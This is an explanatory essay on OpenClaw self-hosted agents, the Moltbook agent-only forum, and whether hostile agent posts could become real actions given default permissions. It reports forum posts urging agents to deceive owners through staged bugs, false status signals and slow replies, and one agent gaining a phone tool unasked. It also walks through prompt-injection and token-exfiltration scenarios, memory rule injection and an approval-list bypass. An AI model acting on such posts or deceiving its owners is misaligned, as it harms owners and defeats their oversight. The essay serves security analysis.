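# What self-hosted AI agents could do, and whether it made their hostile forum posts matter

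## OpenClaw agents, the Moltbook forum and the question they raised

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer and give it tasks by text message. Moltbook is an internet forum whose rules allow only AI agents to post. Both became widely known in late January 2026, when hobbyists connected their OpenClaw agents to the forum and journalists found, among a great deal of spam and philosophy, posts that called for the end of humanity. The posts caused alarm partly because the agents seemed hostile to people, and partly because, depending on how their owners had set them up, the agents could also run commands on a computer, send email and spend money. People therefore asked whether an agent that posted a threat could carry it out, and whether other agents that read the threat might act on it.

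### From chatbot to agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in reply. A simple chatbot passes the user's message to the model and displays the answer. The answer has no further effect unless a person reads it and acts on it.

An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, by the computer scientist Cohney (2026), describes the cycle. Instead of answering at once, the model outputs a request to run a command on the computer. When the command finishes, the software pastes the result back to the model, which treats it as if the user had typed it and generates another response. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete, and the user receives a final message. Each request is a tool call. The model only produces text in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries out the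 request.

Suppose an agent's owner (the person who sets it up, runs it and can change or withdraw its permissions) writes, "Move my dentist appointment to Friday." The software sends the model this message and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to look up the calendar. The software looks it up, adds the entry to the text so far and sends everything back. The model then returns a request to email the dentist. The software sends the email and adds the dentist's reply to the text when it arrives. The text that the model receives at each turn is its context window, which has a limited size. The model has only this text and its training to work from. The dentist's email is in the same window as the owner's request, and a language model has no fully reliable way to tell the two kinds of text apart.

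What an agent can do therefore depends on its permissions at least as much as on its model. A correct command to delete a folder does nothing if the software has no tool for running commands, or if the agent's user account lacks permission to delete that folder. The broadest permission owners commonly grant is shell access, which lets the agent run any command its user account is allowed to run.

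### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It became Clawdis in December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Three days later he settled on OpenClaw.

The program runs permanently in the background on the owner's machine. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes three main parts. A gateway manages connections to messaging services and runs the tools. Skills are add-ons of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach the agent a task. The heartbeat is a timer that starts the agent, by default every 30 minutes, and has it work through a checklist without any message from its owner. In daily use, the heartbeat is the main difference between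 an OpenClaw agent and a chatbot, because the agent may read, write and send things while its owner is asleep.

The agent keeps its memory and character between sessions in plain text files called workspace files. The article *Agents Unleashed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the default files as USER.md (information about the owner), IDENTITY.md (information about the agent), SOUL.md (rules for its behaviour), TOOLS.md (notes on its tools) and HEARTBEAT.md (instructions for its timed runs). Both the owner and the agent can edit them. An owner can give the agent a taste for prophecy, for example, by writing a few lines into SOUL.md.

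Steinberger's program ran on people's own hardware because a personal assistant is more useful when it can open its owner's files directly and use the messaging apps the owner already uses. The language model usually runs on the servers of a company that charges for use, though owners can also host one locally. Some owners wanted the agent to run constantly without exposing their main computer, so they bought a separate small computer for it. According to *Agents Unleashed*, this demand sold out Apple's Mac Mini.

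The project spread very fast after a post on Hacker News, a technology news forum, drew attention to it in late January. *Agents Unleashed* reports 2 million visitors within a few days and "millions of installations", but gives no source for the installations figure. A firmer figure is the 247,000 users who had starred the project by 2 March 2026 on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. A star is a bookmark, so this measures interest rather than use. By then one of OpenClaw's maintainers had warned that the software was far too dangerous for anyone who did not know how to run a command line.

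On 14 February Steinberger announced that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026.

### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 and named it after Moltbot, as OpenClaw was then called. He wanted his own agent to do more than answer his email, and he has said that it wrote all of the site's code. The forum resembles Reddit, with threads, comments, votes and topic groups called submolts. People can read everything, but the site has no buttons for them to post, comment or vote.

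To join Moltbook, an agent registers with a single request to the site's server, and its owner then claims it by confirming an email address and publishing a post on X (formerly Twitter). The agent gets Moltbook's instructions as a skill. Zerhoudi and colleagues reproduce the one that tells the agent to add an entry to its heartbeat checklist: if 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, fetch a file from Moltbook's server and follow it. The file tells the agent to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) gives the interval as about four hours. The figures may differ because Moltbook revised its instructions more than once in the early weeks.

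Moltbook had trouble enforcing its rule that only agents post. An agent posts by running a command, and Cohney points out that a person can type the same command into a terminal. In February Moltbook added a test meant to keep people out, an arithmetic puzzle in garbled text that a model can solve within the time limit but a person usually cannot. A person can still give the puzzle to a model. The claim on X links an account to somebody, but it does not show that a model wrote any given post.

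Membership figures need similar care. In the first week of February the site reported more than 1.6 million registered agents. The security company Wiz, which had gained access to the database, found about 17,000 owners behind them. Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press that he had used his own agent to register a million accounts (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*).

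Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price, and it hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. An internal post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* suggests that Meta was interested in a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Moltbook counted 2,895,874 registered agents on 6 June 2026, of which 206,839, or about 7 percent, were human-verified. Neither number measures how many agents were active.

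### The posts that caused alarm

A hostile post here means one that threatens people, calls for harm to them or urges agents to act against them or their owners. The best-known example, "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", appeared within days of the launch. LBC's *'We are the new gods'* quotes its claims that people "are made of rot and greed" and are an error to "be corrected by fire", and reports that it drew tens of thousands of upvotes. Other agents objected. One replied that humans had invented mathematics, gone to the moon and written the code that created agents, and another refused to discuss a call for genocide. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* also quotes the manifesto and adds that its author seemed to have disappeared from the platform.

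Less theatrical posts discussed how agents relate to the people in charge of them. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) reproduces one that describes human supervision as a leash and a security vulnerability. Commenters agreed that agents should build systems that do not depend on human attention. The paper also describes posts that advise agents to manage their owners secretly by staging bugs, sending false status signals or deliberately replying slowly.

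Many observers found such material unsurprising. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that models have absorbed both Reddit and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce something like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. Tech Brew (2026) likewise wrote that any version of the site would probably have included a manifesto for destroying humanity. There was also doubt about how much of the famous posts agents had written, and Li (2026) concluded that the viral ones were overwhelmingly driven by people.

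These explanations cover where the words came from, but not what the program that posted them could do. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, stressed to Huamani that agents that carry out tasks on their own are "not science fiction". An old story about a robot uprising, harmless in a book, seemed to call for a second look when it was in the context window of a program with a command line and somebody's email password.

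### The gap between post and action

The gap is between what a post says an agent will do and what the agent's tools and permissions allow. For a chatbot without tools, the gap is complete whatever it threatens. For an OpenClaw agent, it varies with the threat and the owner's settings. Shell access brings an agent no closer to ending the age of humans by fire. But an agent with access to the owner's inbox and an account on a public forum already has everything it needs to publish the owner's private correspondence. Faking a bug or answering slowly requires only ordinary conversation with the owner. In these examples, at least, the gap is widest for the most frightening posts.

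The gap can also change. *Agents Unleashed* describes an owner who woke to a phone call from his agent. By his account, the agent had registered a number and connected itself to a voice service without being told to. If that is accurate, an agent with enough freedom can acquire tools its owner never gave it. A narrow gap removes one obstacle to an act but does not make the act likely, because the model would still have to produce the necessary tool calls.

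A hostile post might matter in either of two ways. It may be evidence of what its author will do, as a threatening letter is. In that case, it matters who or what wrote the post and whether that same author holds the tools. Or the post may work as an instruction that other agents take into their context windows and act on. Then the author's sincerity hardly matters, a person's joke can do as much as a model's output, and the gap to measure is that of each agent that reads the post. Scott Alexander drew a related distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, written after the forum's first weekend. He set aside whether the agents have feelings and asked about causes and effects, such as whether the cryptocurrency site exists when an agent complains about its work on one.

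A harmless case shows how an instruction might spread between agents. Hindustan Times describes a post that urged agents to build things for their owners overnight without asking first. An agent replied that it was "stealing this" and that its owner had just approved a nightly routine. The reply doesn't prove that the agent built anything, and in this case a person had agreed.

### Prompt injection, approval gates and sandboxes

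Security researchers already called the dangerous version of this prompt injection, in which an agent treats outside text as an instruction although its owner did not give it. Cohney's example is an email that tells any bot reading it to find the user's Bitcoin key and send it back. The attacker does not need to break into anything, because the agent fetches the email as part of its work and the text enters the context window alongside the owner's words. Cohney cites the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Moltbook gives a visiting agent the last two, and the owner's files or email supply the private data.

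Moltbook's heartbeat file is hard to classify under this definition. The owner agreed to the skill, and so in a sense to the file, but the file sits on someone else's server and can change without the owner reading the new version.

Two kinds of safeguard can keep what an agent writes from turning into action. The first is an approval gate, which holds an action until a person agrees to it. For example, an agent can propose an email, but it isn't sent until the owner confirms. According to Cohney, agents normally ask for approval before they run a command, but asking slows them down, and many users switch to what the industry calls YOLO mode ("you only live once"), in which the agent runs commands without asking. A gate also offers little protection if the person approves requests without checking them.

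A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. It works without anyone watching, whether the agent has misread its owner or followed a stranger's instructions, but every restriction also rules out something the agent might have been useful for. The separate Mac Mini is a rough sandbox. It protects the documents on the owner's main computer, but if the owner signs the agent in to their everyday email account, the mailbox is as exposed as it would be without the second machine.

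## What the software allowed an agent to do: code, documentation and installed systems

The size of the gap for any one agent depended on its tools and on whether anything could stop a tool call from running. OpenClaw's code and documentation are public, and dated copies show when the developers changed each line, so it is possible to reconstruct fairly closely what a new installation could do in the weeks when Moltbook opened. Owners could change almost every setting, but they all began from the same defaults, and someone who installed the program in a hurry after reading about it probably kept most of them.

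According to the February 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security*, the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, if the owner connects WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. The developers warn that no setup is "perfectly secure". They advise owners to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later, but the software's defaults did not follow this advice.

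### Shell commands and files

Agents run commands through a tool named exec, which passes them to the computer's shell (the program that interprets typed commands). According to OpenClaw's *Exec Tool* (2026), which covers version 2026.2.1 from early February, a command may run for 30 minutes before the software stops it. A command still running after ten seconds moves to the background, so the agent can do something else in the meantime. Separate tools read, write and edit files.

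Commands start in the agent's workspace folder but can name any other file that the user account can open. Shell access can also take the place of many other tools. An agent with no email tool can send a message through a command-line mail program that the owner has set up, and an agent with no browser can fetch a web page with one command. An agent could do harm by, for example, deleting or copying the owner's documents, installing software or tampering with other programs' files, but an ordinary account usually needs an administrator's password to alter the operating system itself.

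The default settings for exec were misleading. The setting for where a command ran defaulted to "sandbox", but sandboxing itself was a separate option that was off by default. The software therefore ran commands directly on the owner's computer without asking for approval. To get approval prompts, the owner had to either route commands explicitly to the "gateway" host and configure approvals there, or switch the sandbox on. An owner who saw the word "sandbox" in the configuration file could easily have concluded that commands were sandboxed. The developers knew of the problem, and OpenClaw's command for auditing an installation warned about this exact combination of settings.

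In early February 2026, a new OpenClaw installation ran shell commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval unless the owner changed that default. Cohney's general account of agents, in which the software asks for approval until an impatient user switches to YOLO mode, does not fit OpenClaw.

Later documentation is plainer about this. By May, OpenClaw's developers described unprompted commands as the "product default" for a single trusted operator and called this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX is short for user experience). Package documentation from the same month uses the industry term YOLO for the default, which applies unless the owner tightens it. The May version of the exec page also describes a repair, under which OpenClaw now refuses to run a command if the owner asks for a sandbox that does not exist. The September version of OpenClaw's *The trust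 boundary* confirms that both the default and the repair were still in place.

| Documentation from | Sandbox by default | Commands on the owner's machine | If the owner chose a sandbox that was not set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Off | No prompts, unless the owner chose the gateway host, which used a list of allowed programs and prompted for others | The command ran on the owner's machine |
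| May 2026 | Off | No prompts, including on the gateway host | The command failed |
| September 2026 | Off | No prompts | The command failed |

The result was the same throughout for an owner who kept the default settings. The developers reason that the program serves one trusted person, so an approval prompt would mostly ask that person to confirm their own request. This is reasonable as long as every instruction comes from the owner, but much less so for an agent that reads a public forum twice an hour, where posts can contain instructions from other people.

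Owners could also take tools away. *Tool Security*, an unofficial reference to the program, lists four tool profiles. The narrowest lets an agent report only its session status, while the coding profile includes file editing, shell commands and the ability to start other agents.

### The browser

The gateway can operate a web browser. The model requests a page, receives its contents as text or an image, and then requests a click or some typing. The browser tool comes with the program, but a new browser isn't logged in to any accounts. The agent gets logged-in sessions when the owner signs in to websites there or connects the browser they already use.

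A website recognises a returning user by a cookie, a small file the browser stores after login. An agent that controls the browser can therefore act as the owner without a password. It could read private messages, post under the owner's name or change account settings. Two-step login offers limited protection, because many sites ask for the second code only at login.

The browser is also a route for prompt injection. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of instructions hidden in a web page that the agent has to summarise. In February, OpenClaw's developers advised owners whose agents had other tools to keep the browser and web search tools off unless the agents needed them.

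### Email and messaging

Owners talk to their agents through messaging services such as Telegram, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack, each of which they must connect. To use the owner's email, the agent needs a skill or another connection to the mailbox. The agent has none of this access until the owner grants it, but granting it is much of the point of the program. In an example from OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0, the owner's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the owner's email and sends the brother the answer.

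The same two permissions, to search a mailbox and to write to a contact, are enough for an agent to send a private email to the wrong person. It could also impersonate its owner, quarrel with the owner's employer or write to everyone in the address book. Nobody can reliably recall a message after it is sent.

By default, the software was stricter about who could write to the agent than about what the agent could do. An unknown person who sent it a direct message received a pairing code that expired after an hour, and the agent ignored the message until the owner approved the sender. This stopped strangers from giving the agent orders through WhatsApp, but not through a web page, email attachment or forum post that the agent opened itself. The developers made this point on the OpenClaw security page, under a heading about prompt injection not needing public messages. Another default added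 to the exposure by putting all direct messages into one main session, so approved people who wrote to the same agent shared a context unless the owner separated their conversations.

Requiring approval for shell commands covers only some of the messages an agent can send. It can hold an email that a skill sends by running a command, but it would not catch a reply sent through a built-in messaging connection, which does not pass through the shell.

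### Stored credentials

An agent that works while its owner sleeps needs stored passwords or their equivalents. Most services issue a token, a long string that works like a key, and OpenClaw keeps these tokens in files. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. They found nearly everything specific to the agent in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The Telegram token is in the main configuration file, the language model keys are in another file, and the WhatsApp credentials are in a separate folder.

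The agent's conversations are also stored there, with the full text of every message and the input and output of every tool. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, so any secret the owner has ever typed into the chat may still be on the disk.

The February documentation recommends file permissions that let only the owner's user account read the folder. These keep out other people who use the computer, but they don't restrict the agent, which runs as the owner's account. An agent with unsandboxed shell access can therefore open its own token files. Once it has sent a token elsewhere, the recipient can use the account it gives access to, without the agent, until the owner cancels the token.

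A better way to handle secrets came a few weeks too late for Moltbook's first wave. According to OpenClaw Hunt's *OpenClaw 2026.2.23 Release Features* (2026), an unofficial set of release notes, that late-February version added commands to find exposed secrets and move them to an external store.

### Payments

There is little first-hand documentation of agents making payments. The February list of the assistant's capabilities includes no wallet, card or shopping tool, and Gruber and Hilgert give email, the browser, calendars and files as examples of what skills can do. In reports of agents that spend money, the owner had added that ability.

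An agent could plausibly gain the ability to spend money in several ways. A browser logged in to a shop may have a card saved there. A payment service or cryptocurrency wallet may accept commands from anyone with the right key, which may be in a file the agent can read. An owner might also install a skill for buying things. In each case, only the shop, bank or wallet limits how much can be lost, because OpenClaw's own gates apply to commands and don't track amounts of money.

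An agent can spend its owner's money without a wallet, because owners who pay a model company by use are charged for every turn. Gruber and Hilgert found that the transcripts record the cost of each reply. An agent that gets stuck in a loop, or that a forum post persuades to argue all night, can run up a bill with only the permissions every such agent has.

### Memory and the workspace files

The software used the workspace files from its first start, and Gruber and Hilgert describe how they work in practice. SOUL.md contains personality traits and safety boundaries. TOOLS.md may list other computers that the agent can log in to. MEMORY.md holds selected long-term facts, and the software inserts it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. The agent also writes daily notes, for example when its owner says "remember this". It reads the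 two most recent at the start of a session, following an instruction in another file, AGENTS.md.

The agent edits these files with the same tools it uses on any other document. On its first run it follows a file named BOOTSTRAP.md and then deletes it. An assistant needs to update its notes to work well, but this access means the agent can also rewrite its own rules of conduct. OpenClaw's developers call such written rules "soft guidance only" and say that hard enforcement has to come from tool restrictions, approvals, sandboxes and limits on who may message the agent.

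An agent's memory can preserve the content of a hostile post after the post is deleted. Suppose an agent reads a post saying that loyal agents should conceal errors from their owners, and it adds a summary to MEMORY.md. If Moltbook deleted the post an hour later, the summary would still be in the agent's instructions the next morning, with no sign that it came from a stranger. Wang and colleagues call this persistent memory rule injection. Because the file is plain text, the owner can open it and find the line, and the session transcript shows when the agent wrote it.

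A restriction that confines the agent's file tools to its workspace does not help here, because the workspace is where these files are.

### The heartbeat and scheduled jobs

The heartbeat was also on by default. Dated lines in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025) show that the developers had documented the 30-minute interval by 21 January 2026, a week before Moltbook opened. Owners who connected Claude through certain Anthropic sign-in methods got a one-hour interval instead. The checklist file was optional. According to documentation from the spring, each heartbeat is a turn in the agent's main session, which holds the owner's own conversation, so that OpenClaw can bring up anything that needs the owner's attention.

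Scheduled jobs are more precise. A job can run once at a set time, at a fixed interval or by a calendar rule, in either the main session or a separate one. The agent can create jobs itself with a tool called cron, and they continue after the conversation ends. An agent could therefore schedule an embarrassing message days in advance. That doesn't mean agents make such plans, and those tested rarely started work unasked.

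Another tool, gateway, lets an agent change the program's configuration, so in principle an agent could alter the settings that restrict it. The developers recommended denying both tools to any agent that handles untrusted content, along with the tools for starting other agents and sending them messages. Every agent that reads Moltbook handles untrusted content. The software did not deny these tools automatically, so owners had to find the advice and apply it themselves.

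### Why the published analyses seem to disagree

Gruber and Hilgert describe a strict "Policy Enforcement Model", with sandboxing in Docker, a widely used program for running software in isolated containers, and an approval manager that holds risky actions until a person authorises them. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, describe the same software very differently, as a single, permanently running program with access to the whole system. They argue that its worst vulnerabilities came from the same choices that made it easy for non-technical people to use.

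Gruber and Hilgert's description and the documentation are both accurate. Gruber and Hilgert described what the code contains, and wrote that sensitive operations can "potentially" run in containers. The documentation for almost the same version shows that neither the containers nor the approvals did anything until the owner configured them. Gruber and Hilgert designed their experiment to find out which traces an agent leaves on a disk, so it is very good evidence of where tokens and memories are stored, but it does not show whether an approval gate would survive an attack.

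The gates may not have been fully secure even when switched on. One category in Li and colleagues' list of vulnerabilities covers ways around the approval system. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, OpenClaw checked commands against its list of allowed programs before the shell had expanded their abbreviations, so the command that ran could differ from the one that passed the check. Li and colleagues report that public trackers had recorded more than 100 security advisories for OpenClaw by April 2026, though the count also depends on how many people were looking for flaws.

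OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says the sandbox is not a perfect security boundary, but that it materially limits the damage "when the model does something dumb". Only the tools run inside the sandbox, while the gateway stays outside.

Where they differ on how OpenClaw stores data, Gruber and Hilgert's examination of an actual disk is better evidence than Wang and colleagues' survey. Gruber and Hilgert found text files and a small SQLite database. The survey places short-lived data in systems such as Redis and long-term memory in dedicated databases, which is a fair picture of agents in general.

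Skills fall outside most of these protections. A skill's instructions enter the agent's context as if the owner had approved them, and its scripts run with whatever permissions the agent has. Anyone could publish one on ClawHub, the project's marketplace. The security firm Koi checked 2,857 skills there and classified 341, about 12 percent, as malicious. Li and colleagues report that the total later reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. According to Wang and colleagues, Cisco found that 26 percent of about 31,000 agent skills contained at least one vulnerability. The two percentages measure different things, since a vulnerability is usually a mistake rather than a deliberate attack.

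### What owners actually ran

There is much less evidence about owners' settings than about the defaults. Gruber and Hilgert chose Linux for their tests partly because people commonly ran OpenClaw on rented cloud servers. The demand for Mac Minis suggests that others bought a separate small computer. Connected accounts remain exposed in both setups, and owners may feel freer to leave every tool enabled on a machine that has nothing else on it.

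By default the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. This is inconvenient when that computer is in a data centre, so an owner may be tempted to open the gateway to the network. If they do so without setting a password, anyone who finds it can give the agent orders. The February audit command rated this configuration as critical.

Security researchers can scan the internet for such gateways. Their counts are a useful measure of carelessness but a poor measure of how many agents had broad permissions. A gateway behind a home router does not appear in a scan even if its agent has full shell access, and an exposed gateway's agent may have hardly any tools. Exposure is also a different danger from hostile posts, since a person who can reach the gateway directly does not need to persuade the agent through a forum.

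Keeping the gateway local did not fully protect it either. Li and colleagues list a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that could let a malicious website hijack the connection to the gateway. Wang and colleagues cite a report by the company Oasis Security that a web page could take over an agent on the same computer during ordinary browsing, with no action from the user.

Agents post on Moltbook by running a command, so an agent whose owner had copied the developers' strictest recommended settings, which deny shell commands and file access, could not have posted that way. Even without survey data, the agents on the forum can therefore be assumed to come from those with more permissions, whether or not they also had email or a browser.

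### One heartbeat, step by step

An owner might have installed OpenClaw in the first days of February, connected Telegram and a mailbox, added the Moltbook skill and changed nothing else. In this example, the heartbeat timer fires at three in the morning.

The gateway starts a turn in the main session. The model receives the recent conversation with the owner, a list of tools, and the workspace files, including SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. It also receives the checklist from HEARTBEAT.md, which includes the line about Moltbook. More than half an hour has passed since the last visit, so the model outputs a tool call to fetch the current instructions from Moltbook's server.

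If the owner had switched on approvals, the agent's request to run a fetching program would wait for a person. The agent needs that program for every visit, so the owner would soon tire of approving it and add it to the list of allowed programs. A sandbox would restrict the agent more. The containers that OpenClaw now supplies have no network connection by default, so a command inside one could not reach Moltbook. An owner who wanted the agent to use the forum would have to open the network again.

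Without either, the command runs and returns the instructions, which tell the agent to look at the feed. The model makes another request and receives a batch of posts, most of them harmless. One post says that agents have been servants for long enough and gives a command that it claims will free any agent that runs it. The command would actually send the contents of the hidden OpenClaw folder to a stranger's server.

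That post is now in the same context window as the owner's messages and the tool list. OpenClaw can wrap some outside content, such as incoming Gmail messages, in text that marks it as untrusted, but the label is just more text for the model to process and doesn't block anything. Depending on the model, the agent might ignore the post, mock it in a comment or report it to the owner. OpenClaw's developers warn that smaller and cheaper models are generally easier to hijack, and success rates in controlled attacks vary widely.

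Suppose this model outputs the command as a tool call. With the February defaults, the gateway runs it on the owner's computer, where the command can read every token in the folder. The owner is asleep, and nobody has seen the post or the command.

If approvals were on, the tool would immediately return an identification number and a notice that the command was pending. The owner could later refuse the command, or the request would expire and the software would record a denial. This works well if the owner reads each command before approving it. The list of allowed programs is a weaker protection than it looks, because OpenClaw matches a command to the list by the program's location on the disk and does not check what the program is being used for. A program that can fetch a feed from Moltbook can usually also upload a file to someone else. The software rejects commands that chain several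 steps or redirect output to a file, which blocks some tricks but not a plain upload.

A sandbox with an open network would give partial protection. The command would run inside the container, but it would not find the owner's token folder unless the owner had shared that folder. The agent could still reveal what was in its context window, including anything the owner had said in the main session. It could post this in an ordinary Moltbook comment, using the program and website the owner had allowed.

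Then the turn ends. If the model has written a note about the post into one of its workspace files, the note will still be there at half past three. The session transcript will contain the post, the model's request and the command's output, so an owner who reads it can work out what happened. OpenClaw also keeps general log files, but when it next starts it deletes those older than 24 hours.

The same sequence applies if the agent's own reply is hostile without an outside post prompting it. The agent has the same tools, and a gate could stop a command at the same points.

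### OpenClaw 2.0 and the restrictions that followed

Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, kept the central default of leaving sandboxing off, according to TechSpot. In September, OpenClaw described the program's default setup as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, whose commands run on the gateway's computer without prompts. A company that wants more protection has to configure it. The developers provide one command that prints the current settings and another that reports risky ones.

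An owner who did turn on a sandbox got a stronger one than in February. The containers ran without a network connection or administrator rights, and the agent could not switch any command to run on the host while the sandbox was active. A fixed list of credential and system folders stayed out of the container whatever the owner's settings. Owners could also have coding work done on a temporary cloud machine with credentials that expired after ten minutes. The main program kept the long-lived keys, so a hijacked agent on the temporary machine would have access to little worth stealing.

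The new version also handles secrets better. According to TechSpot, it masks requests for credentials, so a password the owner enters never reaches the chat history or the model. Owners can connect the password manager 1Password. Approvals for automated tasks work only once and expire if the task's behaviour changes, so approval of a harmless job does not carry over if the job changes. The protection of secrets on the disk is less certain. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Register, reports that the local store for secrets is not encrypted. If so, an agent with unsandboxed shell access might still be able to read them.

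The setup program now refuses to create a gateway that is open to the network without a password, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). This addresses the careless installations that scans find. But setup also begins by searching the computer for AI accounts the owner already has, so a newcomer can get an agent working with even less effort. New shared sessions let several people work with one agent, though the developers caution that the controls on sharing are not a security boundary. A new incognito mode keeps a conversation out of the normal transcript and memory files, but the agent's tools can still write files and contact outside services. Investigators would have much less evidence of what an agent had done in that mode.

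The heartbeat became easier to see and remove. A reworked version of OpenClaw's documentation describes it as a scheduled job called "Proactive check". Setup creates the job once, and it runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different starting interval. The owner can edit it like any other scheduled job, and it does not come back if deleted.

Other organisations built isolated versions. NVIDIA offers a sandbox named OpenShell and a stricter package named NemoClaw. According to NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026), NemoClaw makes the agent's home folder and its OpenClaw configuration read-only, filters sensitive values out of what the agent inherits from the host computer, and removes tools for compiling programs and probing networks. The agent cannot loosen its own configuration, but it still has folders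 for its working data. A centre of the United Nations University gave each user a workspace with an isolated browser and a second agent meant to stop injected text from reaching keys.

Li and colleagues counted more than 50 programs derived from OpenClaw and found that they mainly changed its security, how tasks run and where the program is installed. They also compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the owner's own machine and had security fit for a company. These alternatives were aimed mainly at organisations and people already worried about the risk, so a hobbyist who wanted an agent on Moltbook the same day had little reason to choose one.

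Governments could restrict OpenClaw by rule rather than through its settings. It became hugely popular in China in March 2026, when visits from Chinese internet addresses rose by 1,436 percent in a month, according to Li and colleagues. By late 2026 China had limited the software's use in offices.

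## Arguments over when a hostile post matters in practice

OpenClaw's defaults let an agent run commands on its owner's computer without asking. Few people who argued about Moltbook disputed that, but they disagreed about whether it should change how anyone reads a hostile post. The answer depends on how closely a language model's words are connected to its later tool calls.

### The case that permissions raise the stakes

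Kantrowitz (2026) argued in *MoltBook Is A Warning* that these agents differ from a crowd of bots shouting at one another online because they can act. He accepted that Moltbook was mostly role-play, but he expected that a later, more serious version might be harder to restrain.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies helpful promises rather than threats, but its definitions make this argument more exact. It calls a promise an empty commitment if the agent has no tool for the act, if it will not be running when the time comes, or if somebody else would have to do it. For example, a chatbot that offers to remind someone tomorrow cannot keep its promise, because it will not run again until that person writes. The agent's configuration at the time of the promise shows whether any of these conditions holds.

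Threats can be empty for the same reasons. A chatbot that threatens to email its user's employer tomorrow will not be running then, and an agent that announces a general uprising cannot commit other agents to it. But if an OpenClaw agent with a mailbox and a scheduler threatens to email its owner's employer tomorrow, nothing in its configuration prevents it from doing so.

A self-hosted agent posts and acts in the same way, by running commands. An agent that has posted a threat has already completed a tool call that reached the outside world. A person who writes an angry letter still has to leave the house to break a window, but the agent only has to output a different command to act on its threat.

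The usual objection is that the agents are only playing a part. The best reply is probably in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), published more than two years before Moltbook opened. The paper accepts that a chatbot that appears to want to survive is merely playing a character, but points out that an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real harm in character, and that someone tricked into sending it money would take little comfort from learning that it was a performance.

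Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten with the example of a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. He plays the part so faithfully that he recruits a horde, pillages the bank and overthrows the mayor, and by then it hardly matters whether he is still pretending. Likewise, an agent that pretends to write a program and produces one that works has written a program.

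### The case that a hostile post adds little

A hostile post is dangerous when the agent goes on to act on it outside the forum. Sceptics reply that the agents on Moltbook mostly did not. In their view, a model trained on Reddit and science fiction writes the kind of post the forum invites, which completes its task and leaves it no plan to carry out.

Owners may also have asked for dramatic posts. Alexander searched X for the prompts that people had given their agents and found four, mostly along the lines of "go viral" or "post something provocative", though he warned that these were too few to settle much. If an owner asked for provocation, a threatening post mainly shows that the agent follows instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, likewise describes the agents as closer to "directed personas" than independent actors, because files written by people set out the agents'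 beliefs and posting rules.

Another argument is that tools do nothing without a lasting intention. Tang and colleagues trace this idea to Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, whose 1990 paper treats an intention as a choice the agent stays committed to. In this sense, someone who decides in the morning to rob a bank and has forgotten by lunch did not intend to rob it.

Alexander thought that most Moltbook agents founded religions and political movements easily but rarely continued them. After three days, the forum was already full of abandoned projects. He blamed the agents' short time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time. He used a figure of four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which many of the agents ran on, and that is long enough to write a manifesto but not to build a movement around it.

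Laboratory tests also suggest that agents are poor at following through on intentions. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models in eight configurations over a simulated seven-day week, in which agents had to carry on with one activity while watching for when deferred tasks fell due. The best, an agent based on GPT-5.4, scored 65.1 percent on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and mistaken ones. Users had wanted these tasks done, and an agent seems unlikely to follow through on a grudge from a forum more reliably.

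Posts can also be false. *Welcome to Moltbook*, a round-up of early reactions, quotes an owner whose agent described a conversation with him that never happened. He guessed that about 90 percent of the anecdotes on the forum were invented. An agent's claim that it has locked its owner out, or intends to, may also be invented.

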